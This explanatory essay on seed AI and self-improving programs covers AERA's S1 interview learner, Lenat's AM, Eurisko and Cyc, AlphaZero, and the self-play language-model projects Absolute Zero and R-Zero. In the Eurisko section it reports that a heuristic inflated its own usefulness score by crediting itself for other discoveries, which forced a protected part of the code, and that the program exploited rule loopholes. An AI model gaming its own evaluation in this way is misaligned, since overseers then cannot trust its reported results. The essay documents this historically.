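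Later writers have revised the larger number in both directions. Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra counted only nervous systems, whereas anyone repeating evolution on computers would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation could have been powered by the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. They got an upper limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at that of a whole body. These limits are close to Cotra's figure but don't address Sempere's objection, because a simulation would also have to compute things that no animal computes, such as the course of a river.

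Cotra treated 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, since engineers may need less trial and error than evolution did. The overall forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that this date is too late. It mainly attributes the error to Cotra's expectation that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200%. Researchers are thus doing some of evolution's work themselves, as Turing expected. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* extends Turing's comparison by matching each training run to one animal's lifetime of learning.

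### Knowledge that is not in the genes

People know a great deal that their genes do not specify. This post-genomic knowledge includes what they learn from experience and from culture. Like the seed with a camera, a child soon takes in more data than it started with. By a common estimate, one human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, so in about ten minutes it delivers as many bits as the genome contains.

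Children deprived of normal care show how much the genome relies on other people. In 1970, social workers in Los Angeles found a thirteen-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her shut in a room with hardly anyone to talk to. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. Her case is hard to interpret because she had also suffered hunger and violence and may have had a disability from birth.

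A randomized trial in Romania gives better evidence. Researchers in the Bucharest Early Intervention Project drew lots to decide which of 136 young children in institutions would move to foster families. At four and a half, the children assigned to foster care had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay. Local children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109. Because assignment was random, genes cannot explain the gap between the first two groups.

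Children do not need a teacher for everything, though. Baum notes that groups of children can build a full language out of the makeshift mixture their parents speak, which groups of adults cannot do. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Genes seem to prepare children strongly for language, but children need other people around them to develop one.

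Most of what an educated adult knows comes from cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds to it, so knowledge grows beyond what anyone could discover alone. Gershenson, in *Behaviour-based Knowledge Systems*, notes that our DNA has changed little in ten thousand years, while the range of problems people can solve has grown enormously. He even supposes that without culture we would be at a lower level than social primates. Baum similarly attributes most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence to programs that people pass on through speech. If so, Berglas's 11 kilobytes might be enough to make an ape that can join in a culture, but they contain hardly any of the culture's knowledge.

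Intelligent adults can fail badly when they lack local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The two men had plenty of nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha ate, but probably prepared it in a way that left it harmful. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

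Nobody could absorb every discovery, even if all of them were written down. Someone who read 300 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would finish about 7 billion words in seventy years, or some 90,000 books. The largest libraries hold tens of millions of books, and their contents overlap with the text used to train language models. Making discoveries takes far longer than reading about them, so a society can know as much as it does only because its members divide the work and keep records.

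### What the human case supports

Humans are strong evidence that a mind can learn far more than its inherited starting point specifies. But children also learn from teachers and culture, so they don't show that a small seed can find everything out for itself.

Humanity as a whole is closer to being a seed than a single person is. All of human culture grew out of genomes like ours and contact with the world, since no outside teacher gave our ancestors farming or geometry. This took about 300,000 years and involved roughly 100 billion people. Designers who want a seed to rediscover what people know should therefore compare it with the whole species, although machines might work much faster and share what they learn more easily.

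Neither comparison suggests that a good seed is simple or easy to find, because the genome came from an immense search that engineers cannot repeat.

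## How would a designed seed work?

Engineers designing a seed have to decide what a system must have before it can learn the rest. Kristinn Thórisson, Eric Nivel and colleagues at Reykjavik University made the most developed attempt, an architecture called AERA. In 2013 they reported that a system built on it had learned to conduct a spoken interview by watching people do it.

### Building a mind, or letting it build itself

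Thórisson calls the usual way of making AI "constructionist". Engineers who make a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, work out what kinds of rooms it will clean, choose its sensors and write rules for the situations they can foresee. They may let the robot learn a few settings, but they decide what it learns and from which inputs. If it encounters something they did not foresee, they have to redesign it.

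One argument against building a general intelligence by hand is that it would take too much work, as Turing also thought. Another, which Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues make in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), is that a hand-built system is likely to fail in unpredictable ways once its surroundings no longer match what its designers expected. Thórisson's alternative is "constructivist" AI, in which designers give the system the means to build its own knowledge. The word comes from psychology, where Jean Piaget held that children construct their understanding of the world through their own activity.

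These are good arguments against writing an adult mind by hand, but they do not favour AERA over other learning systems. In most machine learning, designers don't have to write down the knowledge either. Thórisson thinks neural networks leave too many decisions to people, but people also wrote AERA's learning procedures by hand.

### Self-programming

A computer can perform a fixed set of basic actions. Thórisson and colleagues define self-programming as a system's combining such actions into new programs, using principles that its designers supplied but settling the details at run time from its own experience. They distinguish three levels:

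1. The system writes new programs from the actions it already has.
2. It also creates new basic actions.
3. It also changes the principles by which it does these things.

Suppose a robot can grip, lift and turn. At level one, it might work out how to open a jar. At level two, it might add a new kind of grip to its basic actions. At level three, it might change how it devises programs, for instance by testing them in simulation first. Only level three is recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

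By this definition, training a neural network is not self-programming, because it only adjusts numbers inside a program that people wrote. But the distinction is not entirely sharp. Training changed only the numbers in the rule 54 network, yet the network probably learned to apply the rule one step at a time, a procedure that nobody gave it.

Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge that self-programming does not in itself make a system better. Each level adds flexibility but makes the system less stable and harder to analyse. A self-programming system has more ways to go wrong than an ordinary one, so it may well do worse without good guiding principles. Some program at the lowest level must also stay fixed, as Turing thought.

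Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, give three requirements for a system that grows in this way:

- **Autocatalytic.** The system's components create further components as they run, and the system removes those that perform badly. Chemists use the word for a set of substances that help to produce one another.
- **Endogenous.** The system's behaviour comes from its own goals and operation. People can instruct it, but it weighs their instructions against what it knows.
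- **Reflective.** The system can examine its own workings and change them.

The designers still choose its highest goals, and they keep the part that manages those goals out of its reach.

### What the seed contains

AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) has two main parts, an executive and a memory. The executive is a fixed program that runs everything else. The memory contains what the system knows, and the seed is the knowledge that designers put there at the start.

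The seed includes the system's highest goals, which Nivel and colleagues call drives. A drive may be something the system cannot observe directly, such as "keep operating successfully". The designers therefore add a few models that connect the drives to observable events. They might specify that a reward from the owner is evidence of success. The seed also contains commands for moving the body, categories for sensor readings, and some initial models of what the commands do.

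Nivel and colleagues also let AERA use purpose-built devices for jobs such as speech recognition. They reason that a specialized solution is always more efficient when engineers can define a job exactly. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the seed look smaller than it is. If the seed means everything the designers supply, it also includes the executive and the devices. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, on the project's website, accepts that no system can be built completely from scratch.

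### Predicting, planning and learning from surprise

AERA records each observation as a fact, with a probability from 0 to 1 that it is true and a time interval in which it is supposed to hold. A model is a small piece of code that links two patterns, a supposed cause on the left and its effect on the right. For example, the left side could be "a hand that is holding an object moves to place P", and the right side "the object is at P". The patterns contain variables, so the same model works for any object and any place.

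AERA can use each model in two directions. If an observation matches the left side, AERA predicts the right side (forward chaining). If a goal matches the right side, the left side becomes a subgoal (backward chaining). Suppose the goal is to have a red cube at the edge of the table. Working backward, AERA gets the subgoal of moving the hand to the edge while it holds the cube. Another model supplies the subgoal of grabbing the cube, and AERA continues until it reaches commands that the body can carry out.

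Before acting, AERA simulates its subgoals by chaining forward from them. If the simulation predicts that a subgoal would make another current goal fail, AERA keeps whichever goal has the higher expected value. AERA also drops a subgoal if it has a better way to reach the same result.

Models can also refer to other models. Whenever a model makes a prediction, the executive records this as a new fact, and AERA can learn from such facts as it does from sensory ones. For example, it might learn that the model for moving objects works only after the hand has grabbed something.

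AERA forms new models when something surprises it, either because a prediction fails or because a goal comes true without any model having predicted it. For each prediction and goal, it stores relevant events until the deadline. After a surprise, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It sets aside events that existing models have already used.
2. It makes a candidate model from each remaining event, with that event as the cause and the surprise as the effect.
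3. It replaces particular values with variables and looks for simple relations between them, such as "two seconds later" or "three times as far".
4. It lets the candidates make predictions and keeps count of the results.

The reasoning behind this is that whatever came first may have been the cause. That is often wrong, so AERA makes many guesses and relies on later experience to eliminate the bad ones. It measures a model's reliability as

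R = e⁺ / (e + 1)

where e is the number of predictions with a known outcome and e⁺ is the number that were correct. A model that has been right once out of once scores only 0.5, while one that has been right 99 times out of 99 scores 0.99. New models therefore have little influence until evidence builds up in their favour.

If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA stops acting on it but keeps checking its predictions, so the model can recover. Below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes it. Each model is small, so adding or removing one rarely disrupts the rest. Unlike a Gödel machine, AERA therefore does not have to prove in advance that a change will help.

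A model can predict well and still be wrong about causes. A falling barometer often precedes rain, so AERA might form a model in which the barometer causes the rain. The model would predict well as long as AERA only watched. If AERA had a goal of making it rain and pushed the needle down, the prediction would probably fail, and the model's reliability would drop. But AERA would find it much harder to discover that air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, unless it could observe air pressure separately. Nivel and colleagues say the current system has difficulty with hidden causes.

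### Which bus goes to the university?

Nivel and colleagues illustrate how AERA refines a model with an example about buses in Reykjavik. AERA starts with a very general model, in which a bus of any colour, with any number and any licence plate, goes to the university. It then observes four buses:

| Colour | Number | Plate | Went to the university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 19 | SX445 | Yes |
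| Yellow | 19 | KH203 | Yes |
| Yellow | 14 | PK238 | No |
| Yellow | 15 | UH714 | No |

AERA stores the exact description of the first bus as a condition under which the general model works. The second bus differs only in its plate, so AERA adds a broader condition that covers a yellow number 19 bus with any plate. With two successes, this condition has a reliability of 2/3.

AERA stores the third bus as a condition under which the model fails. The fourth bus has a different number and plate, so AERA forms another broad condition for failure, which covers any yellow bus regardless of number or plate. But this includes the number 19, which does go to the university. After four buses, the broad conditions for success and failure both score 2/5. AERA resolves the conflict by adding a model that makes the number 19 an exception to the condition for failure.

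If more number 19 buses reach the university, AERA will eventually delete the descriptions of particular buses, because the broader condition is more useful. The next time its goal is to reach the university, it will look for a bus with the right colour and number and ignore the licence plate. It will then arrive without having met every condition of the original model. Since that model did not predict this success, AERA will form a simpler one that leaves out plates.

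AERA still has no reason to ignore colour, because all four buses were yellow. A red number 19 would not meet the condition for success, so AERA would not plan to take it. But the general model would keep making predictions in the background. If AERA saw a red number 19 arrive at the university, the surprise would presumably lead it to drop colour from the condition too.

The example also leaves out a large part of the problem. AERA's inputs already come divided into a bus's colour, number and plate, so it does not have to discover those categories. A person at a real bus stop also sees advertisements, dents and passengers, and has to work out which features are worth considering. The more of this work designers do in advance, the closer they come to the constructionist method that Thórisson criticises.

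### Sharing out limited time

A system with thousands of models can't apply all of them to every event. AERA therefore divides its work into small jobs, each of which applies one program to one input, and runs the jobs with the highest priority first. For a prediction, the priority is

priority = utility of the model × urgency of the input × likelihood of the input

A model's utility depends on the most valuable unmet goal it has helped produce. An input becomes more urgent as its deadline approaches, and the input's likelihood depends on the reliability of the models that led to it. If four models in a chain each have a reliability of 0.9, the likelihood of the conclusion is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Long chains of reasoning therefore tend to lose priority unless their models are very reliable. AERA prioritizes planning similarly, giving more time to goals that seem reachable based on its predictions.

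If a bus is about to leave, AERA works out whether to board it and puts off planning for tomorrow. When it has spare time, it runs less urgent jobs. AERA has no separate modules for attention, planning and learning, because all three result from the order in which it runs its small jobs.

AERA thus avoids the impossible amount of computation that ideal learners such as AIXI require, but it cannot guarantee a good answer, only a reasonable effort in the time available. Search also remains difficult. If the only way to open a coconut takes twenty steps, and the first nineteen look useless, AERA will probably abandon the sequence before reaching the last step.

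This approach owes much to Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. His system NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, also treats every belief as open to revision and divides its time among many small tasks. It gives each belief two numbers, the proportion of the evidence that supports it and a confidence value that grows with the amount of evidence. AERA's reliability score is in effect the product of two such numbers.

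According to Nivel and colleagues, NARS in 2013 could make more kinds of inference than AERA, including analogies, and was better at abstraction. But time was peripheral to its logic, which made it difficult to use for controlling machines in real time. AERA attaches a time interval to every fact. With NARS, Wang wants to capture features of human intelligence, while Nivel and colleagues want AERA to control machinery such as robots and power grids.

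### Learning to conduct an interview

The main test of AERA was a system called S1. It came out of a project that received a two-million-euro grant from the European Union in 2009, according to IIIM, a research institute in Reykjavik where Thórisson also works.

S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview in a virtual room. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and each person saw the other as an animated figure across a table with objects on it. S1 received the positions of their body parts, words from a commercial speech recogniser, and information about pitch and pauses. After watching for a while, it took over as either the interviewer or the interviewee.

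The first experiment was about moving blocks. The interviewer gave instructions such as "take the blue cube" and "put it there", while pointing to a place on the table, and the interviewee obeyed without speaking. S1's seed included:

- four commands: move a hand, grab, release and point;
- categories for the type and colour of an object, a person's role, and speech;
- models of what the commands do, such as how grabbing links an object to a hand;
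- a few goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked something new.

The second experiment used six everyday objects, including a glass bottle and a newspaper. The interviewer asked what they were made of and how people recycle them, and the interviewee answered in full sentences. The team added goals that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. S1 received no grammar, but the team restricted the speech recogniser's output to 100 words because it made so many mistakes. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, give the length of the test recordings, and the 2013 report gives the number of turns:

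| | Moving blocks | Talking about recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | About a dozen words | 100 words |
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Length of test recordings | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, S1 learned that it could ask the interviewee to move an object instead of doing so itself. It also learned to use "it" for the object most important to its current goals. In the second experiment, it learned to ask suitable questions, give correct answers, take turns and point at the right moment. The timing pattern of the questions and answers closely resembled that between two people, although S1 took its turns slightly more slowly and its behaviour was less varied.

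One result suggests that S1 had learned more than a script. It had seen the interviewer interrupt the interviewee near the end, when time was running out. In a test with S1 as the interviewer, the interviewee deliberately took too long over the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted. A system that had only memorised when interruptions occur would have waited until the end.

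The evidence is still much weaker than the perfect score suggests. S1 watched two of the system's developers and was tested with the same two people. The developers chose the topic, the vocabulary and the kinds of sentence, and every answer S1 heard was correct and consistent. Nivel and colleagues expected the skills to carry over to other people, but they report no test with strangers or on another subject. They also did not compare S1 with another learning program, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from AERA's design and how much from a narrow task with well-prepared inputs.

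They say S1 learned the meaning of language as well as its grammar. This is plausible for words such as "take", "there" and "it", because S1 connected them with objects and actions. But it could have learned to say that glass is made from melted minerals just by hearing someone give that answer. The tests do not show that it knew what a mineral was.

The time S1 spent watching is also a concern. The second experiment had roughly eight times as many words as the first, but S1 had to watch for 480 times as long. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the far larger number of ways the words could combine. If the required time kept growing at anything like this rate, S1 could never reach an adult's vocabulary. But two experiments aren't enough to establish a trend, and a system might learn later topics faster by building on earlier ones. In 2013, Nivel and colleagues thought it was too early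 to say whether AERA would scale up.

S1 also learned only by observation. It could not form a hypothesis and test it by experiment, as a child does by dropping a spoon again and again. Thórisson considers this ability essential, and says in IIIM's *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?* that "true understanding comes from interaction and experimentation". The team had tried a simple form of experimentation, exploratory movements, but did not use it in S1 because the designers had to supply the goals by hand.

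### The 2020 hypotheses

Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, turned the ideas behind AERA into a theory of how a machine could learn about anything from a small seed. The theory has seven parts. The first four concern how learning works:

- (a) It is organised around causal relations.
- (b) It starts from observed correlations.
- (c) It uses small models of how things are related.
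- (d) It changes these models through many small steps of reasoning whose conclusions go beyond the evidence, as when AERA guesses a cause.

The fifth hypothesis, (e), is that a machine properly built in this way could learn about any phenomenon in any domain. The last two are conditions for this. The seed must refer to things the machine can observe from "birth" (f), and each new phenomenon must have something in common with what the machine already knows (g).

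The two conditions are reasonable, and they make the claim of generality more modest. If a machine has no sensor that responds to magnetism, even indirectly, it cannot learn about magnets by observation. A machine that understands buses can start learning about trams from the fact that both have numbers and follow routes. A teacher could lead it from familiar things to strange ones, much as a good series of lessons makes a long search manageable. But the designers have to choose the first observable features well, and the hypotheses do not make this easy.

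S1 gives some support to the first four hypotheses, since it used small causal models to learn a fairly complicated task. It gives little support to the fifth, because the designers knew the environment for the two interview experiments beforehand and adapted the goals in the seed to it. A proper test would be to put the same seed and executive in several very different environments that the designers did not know about in advance, and see whether the system learned to cope in each.

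In *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, Thórisson (2021) makes the stronger claim that general machine intelligence is impossible without explicit representations of causes and the ability to reflect on one's own knowledge. In this view, a learner has to explain events to itself to improve what it knows. S1's success can't establish this claim, because it doesn't show that other designs must fail. Language models challenge the claim, since they can do a wide range of intellectual work even though their designers build in neither feature. Thórisson could reply that the models acquire something equivalent in training, but then designers would not need to supply it.

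### What came after S1

In 2021 Thórisson described machines capable of this kind of general learning as still mostly at the "theoretical or blueprint stage", and expected them to become common in industry over the next few decades. OpenAERA's *Publications*, whose newest entries are from 2023, lists later work on transferring knowledge between tasks, reasoning about causes under uncertainty, and getting a system to explain its own actions. The group also developed SAGE, a platform for testing many kinds of learner in different environments. A test of the fifth hypothesis would need a tool of this sort.

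None of the listed titles describes a larger version of the interview experiment or a replication by another group. Most of the papers come from Reykjavik University and IIIM. Outside replication would matter a great deal because the same team designed the architecture, wrote the seed, performed the interviews and judged the results.

Two of AERA's designers have since taken a somewhat different direction. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) define general intelligence in business terms, as the ability to do "work on command". They reject both the view that language models will soon produce it and the view that it cannot exist.

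AERA has also shown less self-improvement than the title of the 2013 report suggests. S1 reached level one of self-programming by combining the actions in its seed into new programs for conducting an interview. But the executive's procedures for forming and testing models stayed the same throughout. Nivel and colleagues had given AERA ways to monitor its own performance and adjust some of its settings, such as how reliable a model must be before AERA acts on it. They also planned to let it convert frequently used groups of models into faster code. But S1 did not use its self-modelling to control itself, so the experiments show a system accumulating knowledge while its way of learning stays fixed. They leave open whether a system that improved its own way of learning would keep getting better at learning.

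## Do self-improving programs run out of steam?

For decades, programs built to improve themselves improved quickly and then stalled, usually at a low level. Some researchers in AI and cognitive science concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they call the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall, who analysed the dispute in 2007, accepts that many learning programs have a limit, but asks whether every possible program must have one.

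Hall compares unlimited self-improvement to the universality of computers. Once a machine is complex enough to run any program, extra rules can make it faster but cannot extend what it can compute. Learning may have a similar threshold, above which a learner can keep improving itself indefinitely.

Hall treats speed as a separate matter. A human-level mind running a thousand times as fast as ours could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But thinking faster would not help chimpanzees build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, because they will never manage it however long they work.

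### The case for and against a ceiling

Hall gives three arguments for a ceiling. The first is that every known animal has one. Crows, parrots and chimpanzees can learn only certain kinds of concept. People learn far more, but they pass through fixed phases, as with language, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No individual has shown runaway self-improvement.

The argument from experience is that researchers have tried to build such a learner since the 1950s and failed. Their systems either learned from experience only within an area the designers had chosen, or were general but "learned" only when someone programmed them.

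The last argument starts from inductive bias, the assumptions a learner brings to its data. Learning with a weak bias is too slow for sizeable problems, and a strong bias speeds learning up by narrowing it, so any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn. This objection would be serious if a learner's bias could never change. Hall replies that people acquire much of their bias through experience, and that when one person's assumptions lead nowhere, someone else can try different ones.

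On the other side, Hall points to evolution. Each structure that evolution builds gives it more parts to combine, and so a larger space to search. By the reasoning behind the bootstrap fallacy, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, it must have some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it. But evolution also had an enormous amount of computation and a changing world of predators and prey that kept creating new problems, so it shows that open-ended improvement is possible, but not that it is possible with few resources.

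Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most compelling. A scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. It has even reached ideas that contradict human intuition, such as that the Earth spins and moves through space. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines and let it do science.

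Hall therefore concludes that unlimited improvement is possible and that science is at least one example of it. He suspects that the average person falls just short of the threshold, so machines would have to reach the level of research scientists, and work as a community, before self-improvement could take off. He expected this to take a long time, partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well.

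Science is good evidence against a fixed ceiling, but it differs from a closed self-improving program because it constantly takes in new measurements and the number of scientists has grown enormously.

### How AM discovered numbers

The programs people most often cite in support of the bootstrap fallacy are AM and Eurisko, both by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall notes the irony that these two came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

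AM, a program Lenat finished in 1976, explored mathematics. Its seed consisted of basic concepts about sets and lists, plus 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try and judging the results. Each concept's definition was a short LISP program. AM kept a ranked list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and ran the relevant heuristics on the task at the top.

AM made new concepts mainly by editing the definitions of old ones. For example, its definition of a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM replaced the first "set" with "list", it got a new concept, a list of sets, and could then look for examples and patterns.

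Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how AM got from there to number theory:

1. AM started with a test of whether two lists are equal, and generalised it to a test of whether they have the same length.
2. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form in which any two lists of the same length would be equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T.
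3. Lenat recognised these rows of Ts as whole numbers and named them "Numbers".
4. AM applied its existing operations to the new objects, which gave it addition and multiplication.
5. It found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, and from this it arrived at the prime numbers.
6. It restricted addition to primes, found that the sums were the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

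This was impressive for a program of its time, but AM then produced less and less of interest. Lenat first thought AM needed new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up, because the rules for exploring sets helped little with primes. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown gave more weight to how AM represented its concepts.

Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of LISP, so a small random change to one often produces another meaningful idea. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew to half a page, and most changes to code that long break it. Lenat concluded in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had been exploring the space of short LISP programs, and that this made its success look "much more like a fluke". Much of the knowledge behind AM's discoveries was therefore already in the programming language.

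Haase adds a different explanation, that AM used CANONIZE only once because the heuristic could not work on its own results. CANONIZE recognised just a few simple ways in which lists can differ, and a row of identical Ts had none of the structure it needed. Haase argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can build further concepts from its new ones. This is a useful test for any system meant to bootstrap, because a program can produce an excellent result and still be unable to build on it.

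### Eurisko and the space fleet

Lenat's remedy was to let the program improve its heuristics too. Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could modify other heuristics or even themselves.

The first attempts almost always produced useless rules. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, one for when to apply it and one for what to do, and random changes to such blocks rarely made sense. Over several years, Lenat split the blocks into dozens of small labelled parts, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Changes then produced valuable heuristics much more often. Eurisko also defined new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

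Eurisko's best-known success was in a national tournament of the wargame *Traveller*, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features. Lenat gave the program 146 hand-entered concepts and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the design, simulated a battle between the old and new fleets, worked out which differences might explain the result, and turned them into rules for the next design.

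After 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost 15 ships and sank 5 of its opponent's 20 or so. It won the 1981 tournament, although nobody involved had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

Eurisko's discoveries were mostly loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that this taught people little about real naval warfare. The simulated battle was Eurisko's verifier, the test of whether a learner's attempt has succeeded, so Eurisko learned whatever worked in the simulation.

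Eurisko also had a good deal of help from Lenat. After every 12 hours or so of running, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

Eurisko did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, a field so new that it had no human experts. There it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once.

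The attempts at deeper self-improvement are the most relevant to the bootstrap fallacy. Lenat let Eurisko rewrite its own control program, but these changes always caused bugs. One new heuristic got nearly the maximum score for usefulness by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Heuristics could change any code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to add a small part of the program that they couldn't modify.

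In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic about Eurisko, but two years later he and his colleagues counted such systems among those that could not scale up.

### Priming the pump

Lenat came to think that AM and Eurisko stalled because they knew too little about the world. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that people learn mostly by comparing new things with things they already know, so "the more we know, the more we can learn". They proposed giving a program a very large body of knowledge first. For example, a program that knew that treating a disease resembles fighting a war could suggest a medical counterpart to a military rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines.

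The result was Cyc, which Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984. Programmers entered common sense by hand, including facts so obvious that nobody writes them down, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the team had put in 100 person-years of work and entered about a million such statements, using some 100,000 basic concepts. He called this a way to "prime the pump". Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it was supposed to gather more by reading and by machine learning, a stage Lenat expected to begin in the mid-1990s.

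Cyc eventually found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people must know each other because they had once sat together. But its makers were still adding knowledge by interviewing experts. Liu's *Cyc* estimates that the project took 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules. Liu judges the project a failure and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, though the company's secrecy makes this hard to check.

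Lenat defended Cyc until his death. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining it with language models. They said that Cyc could show every step of its reasoning and could reason in real time in a very expressive logic, where reasoning is normally far too slow. Neither ability is the self-sustaining learning that Lenat had originally promised.

Cyc was a very large seed, but it did not start to grow by itself. Turing had estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take three thousand person-years, and Cyc used two thirds of that without producing anything like one. Lenat may still have been right that a learner needs broad knowledge before it can learn quickly, but he also thought that entering this knowledge by hand was the only way to begin. He said that statistics could not settle who "they" were in "The police arrested the demonstrators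 because they feared violence". Language models, which learn from the statistics of text, now handle such sentences routinely.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, is a much stronger counterexample to the bootstrap fallacy. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from games it played against itself (self-play), with no pretrained model and no human games. Its seed contained the rules of the game, a learning procedure, and a neural network with random initial connection strengths. The rules also served as the verifier, since they determine who has won.

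For each position, the network gives a probability p(a) for every legal move a, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaZero then explores about 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising. The share of the search that each move receives, π(a), is usually a better guide to good play than the network's first guess. AlphaZero picks a move accordingly and plays on to the end of the game, where the actual result is z. It then adjusts the network to reduce

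(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when its first guess matched the search's conclusions. (The full formula also includes a small penalty for very large connection strengths.) A better network improves the next search, which gives the network something better to imitate. AlphaZero passes Haase's test because each round produces exactly what the next round needs.

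In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised processors. It trained for nine hours in all and played 44 million games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its progress had largely levelled off by the end of training, far above the level of the best human players. But chess itself limits how much a program can improve, since no player can do better than perfect play.

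AlphaZero's success is still narrow, because the program improved its knowledge of one game at a time while its learning procedure stayed the same. Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's knowledge, because it learns only about the kinds of position that it and its copies reach. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned in a similar way. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it.

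### Models that set their own exercises

Most activities outside games have no rules for deciding who has won. Two 2025 projects tried to extend self-play to mathematics and programming by having language models invent their own problems.

In Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a single model both proposes and solves short programming puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. A computer runs the code to check that the puzzle is valid and the answer is correct, so these checks are reliable.

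The model earns a reward for each correct answer. It also earns a reward for proposing a puzzle, equal to 1 − s, where s is the proportion of attempts that succeed, or zero if none does. Proposing a puzzle it always solves therefore earns nothing. The reward is highest for puzzles it can only just solve, so the puzzles keep getting harder as the model improves.

The training began from a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives. But the model was a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, which its makers had already trained on trillions of tokens of text and code. The "zero" in the name refers only to the later stage, which raised the model's average score on standard mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, and on programming tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Larger models gained more. On the training tasks, the smallest model, with three billion parameters, seemed to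 level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones were still improving.

R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, makes two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. It has no outside verifier. The Solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's main reward is

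1 − 2|p − ½|

This is highest when half the answers agree, which suggests that the question is difficult but not hopeless.

Three rounds of training raised a four-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by about 6.5 points, with most of the gain in the first round. As the questions became harder, the model's majority answer was wrong more often, and the share of correct answers in the training data fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. A system trained on its own majority answers will eventually learn mistakes unless something outside it corrects them.

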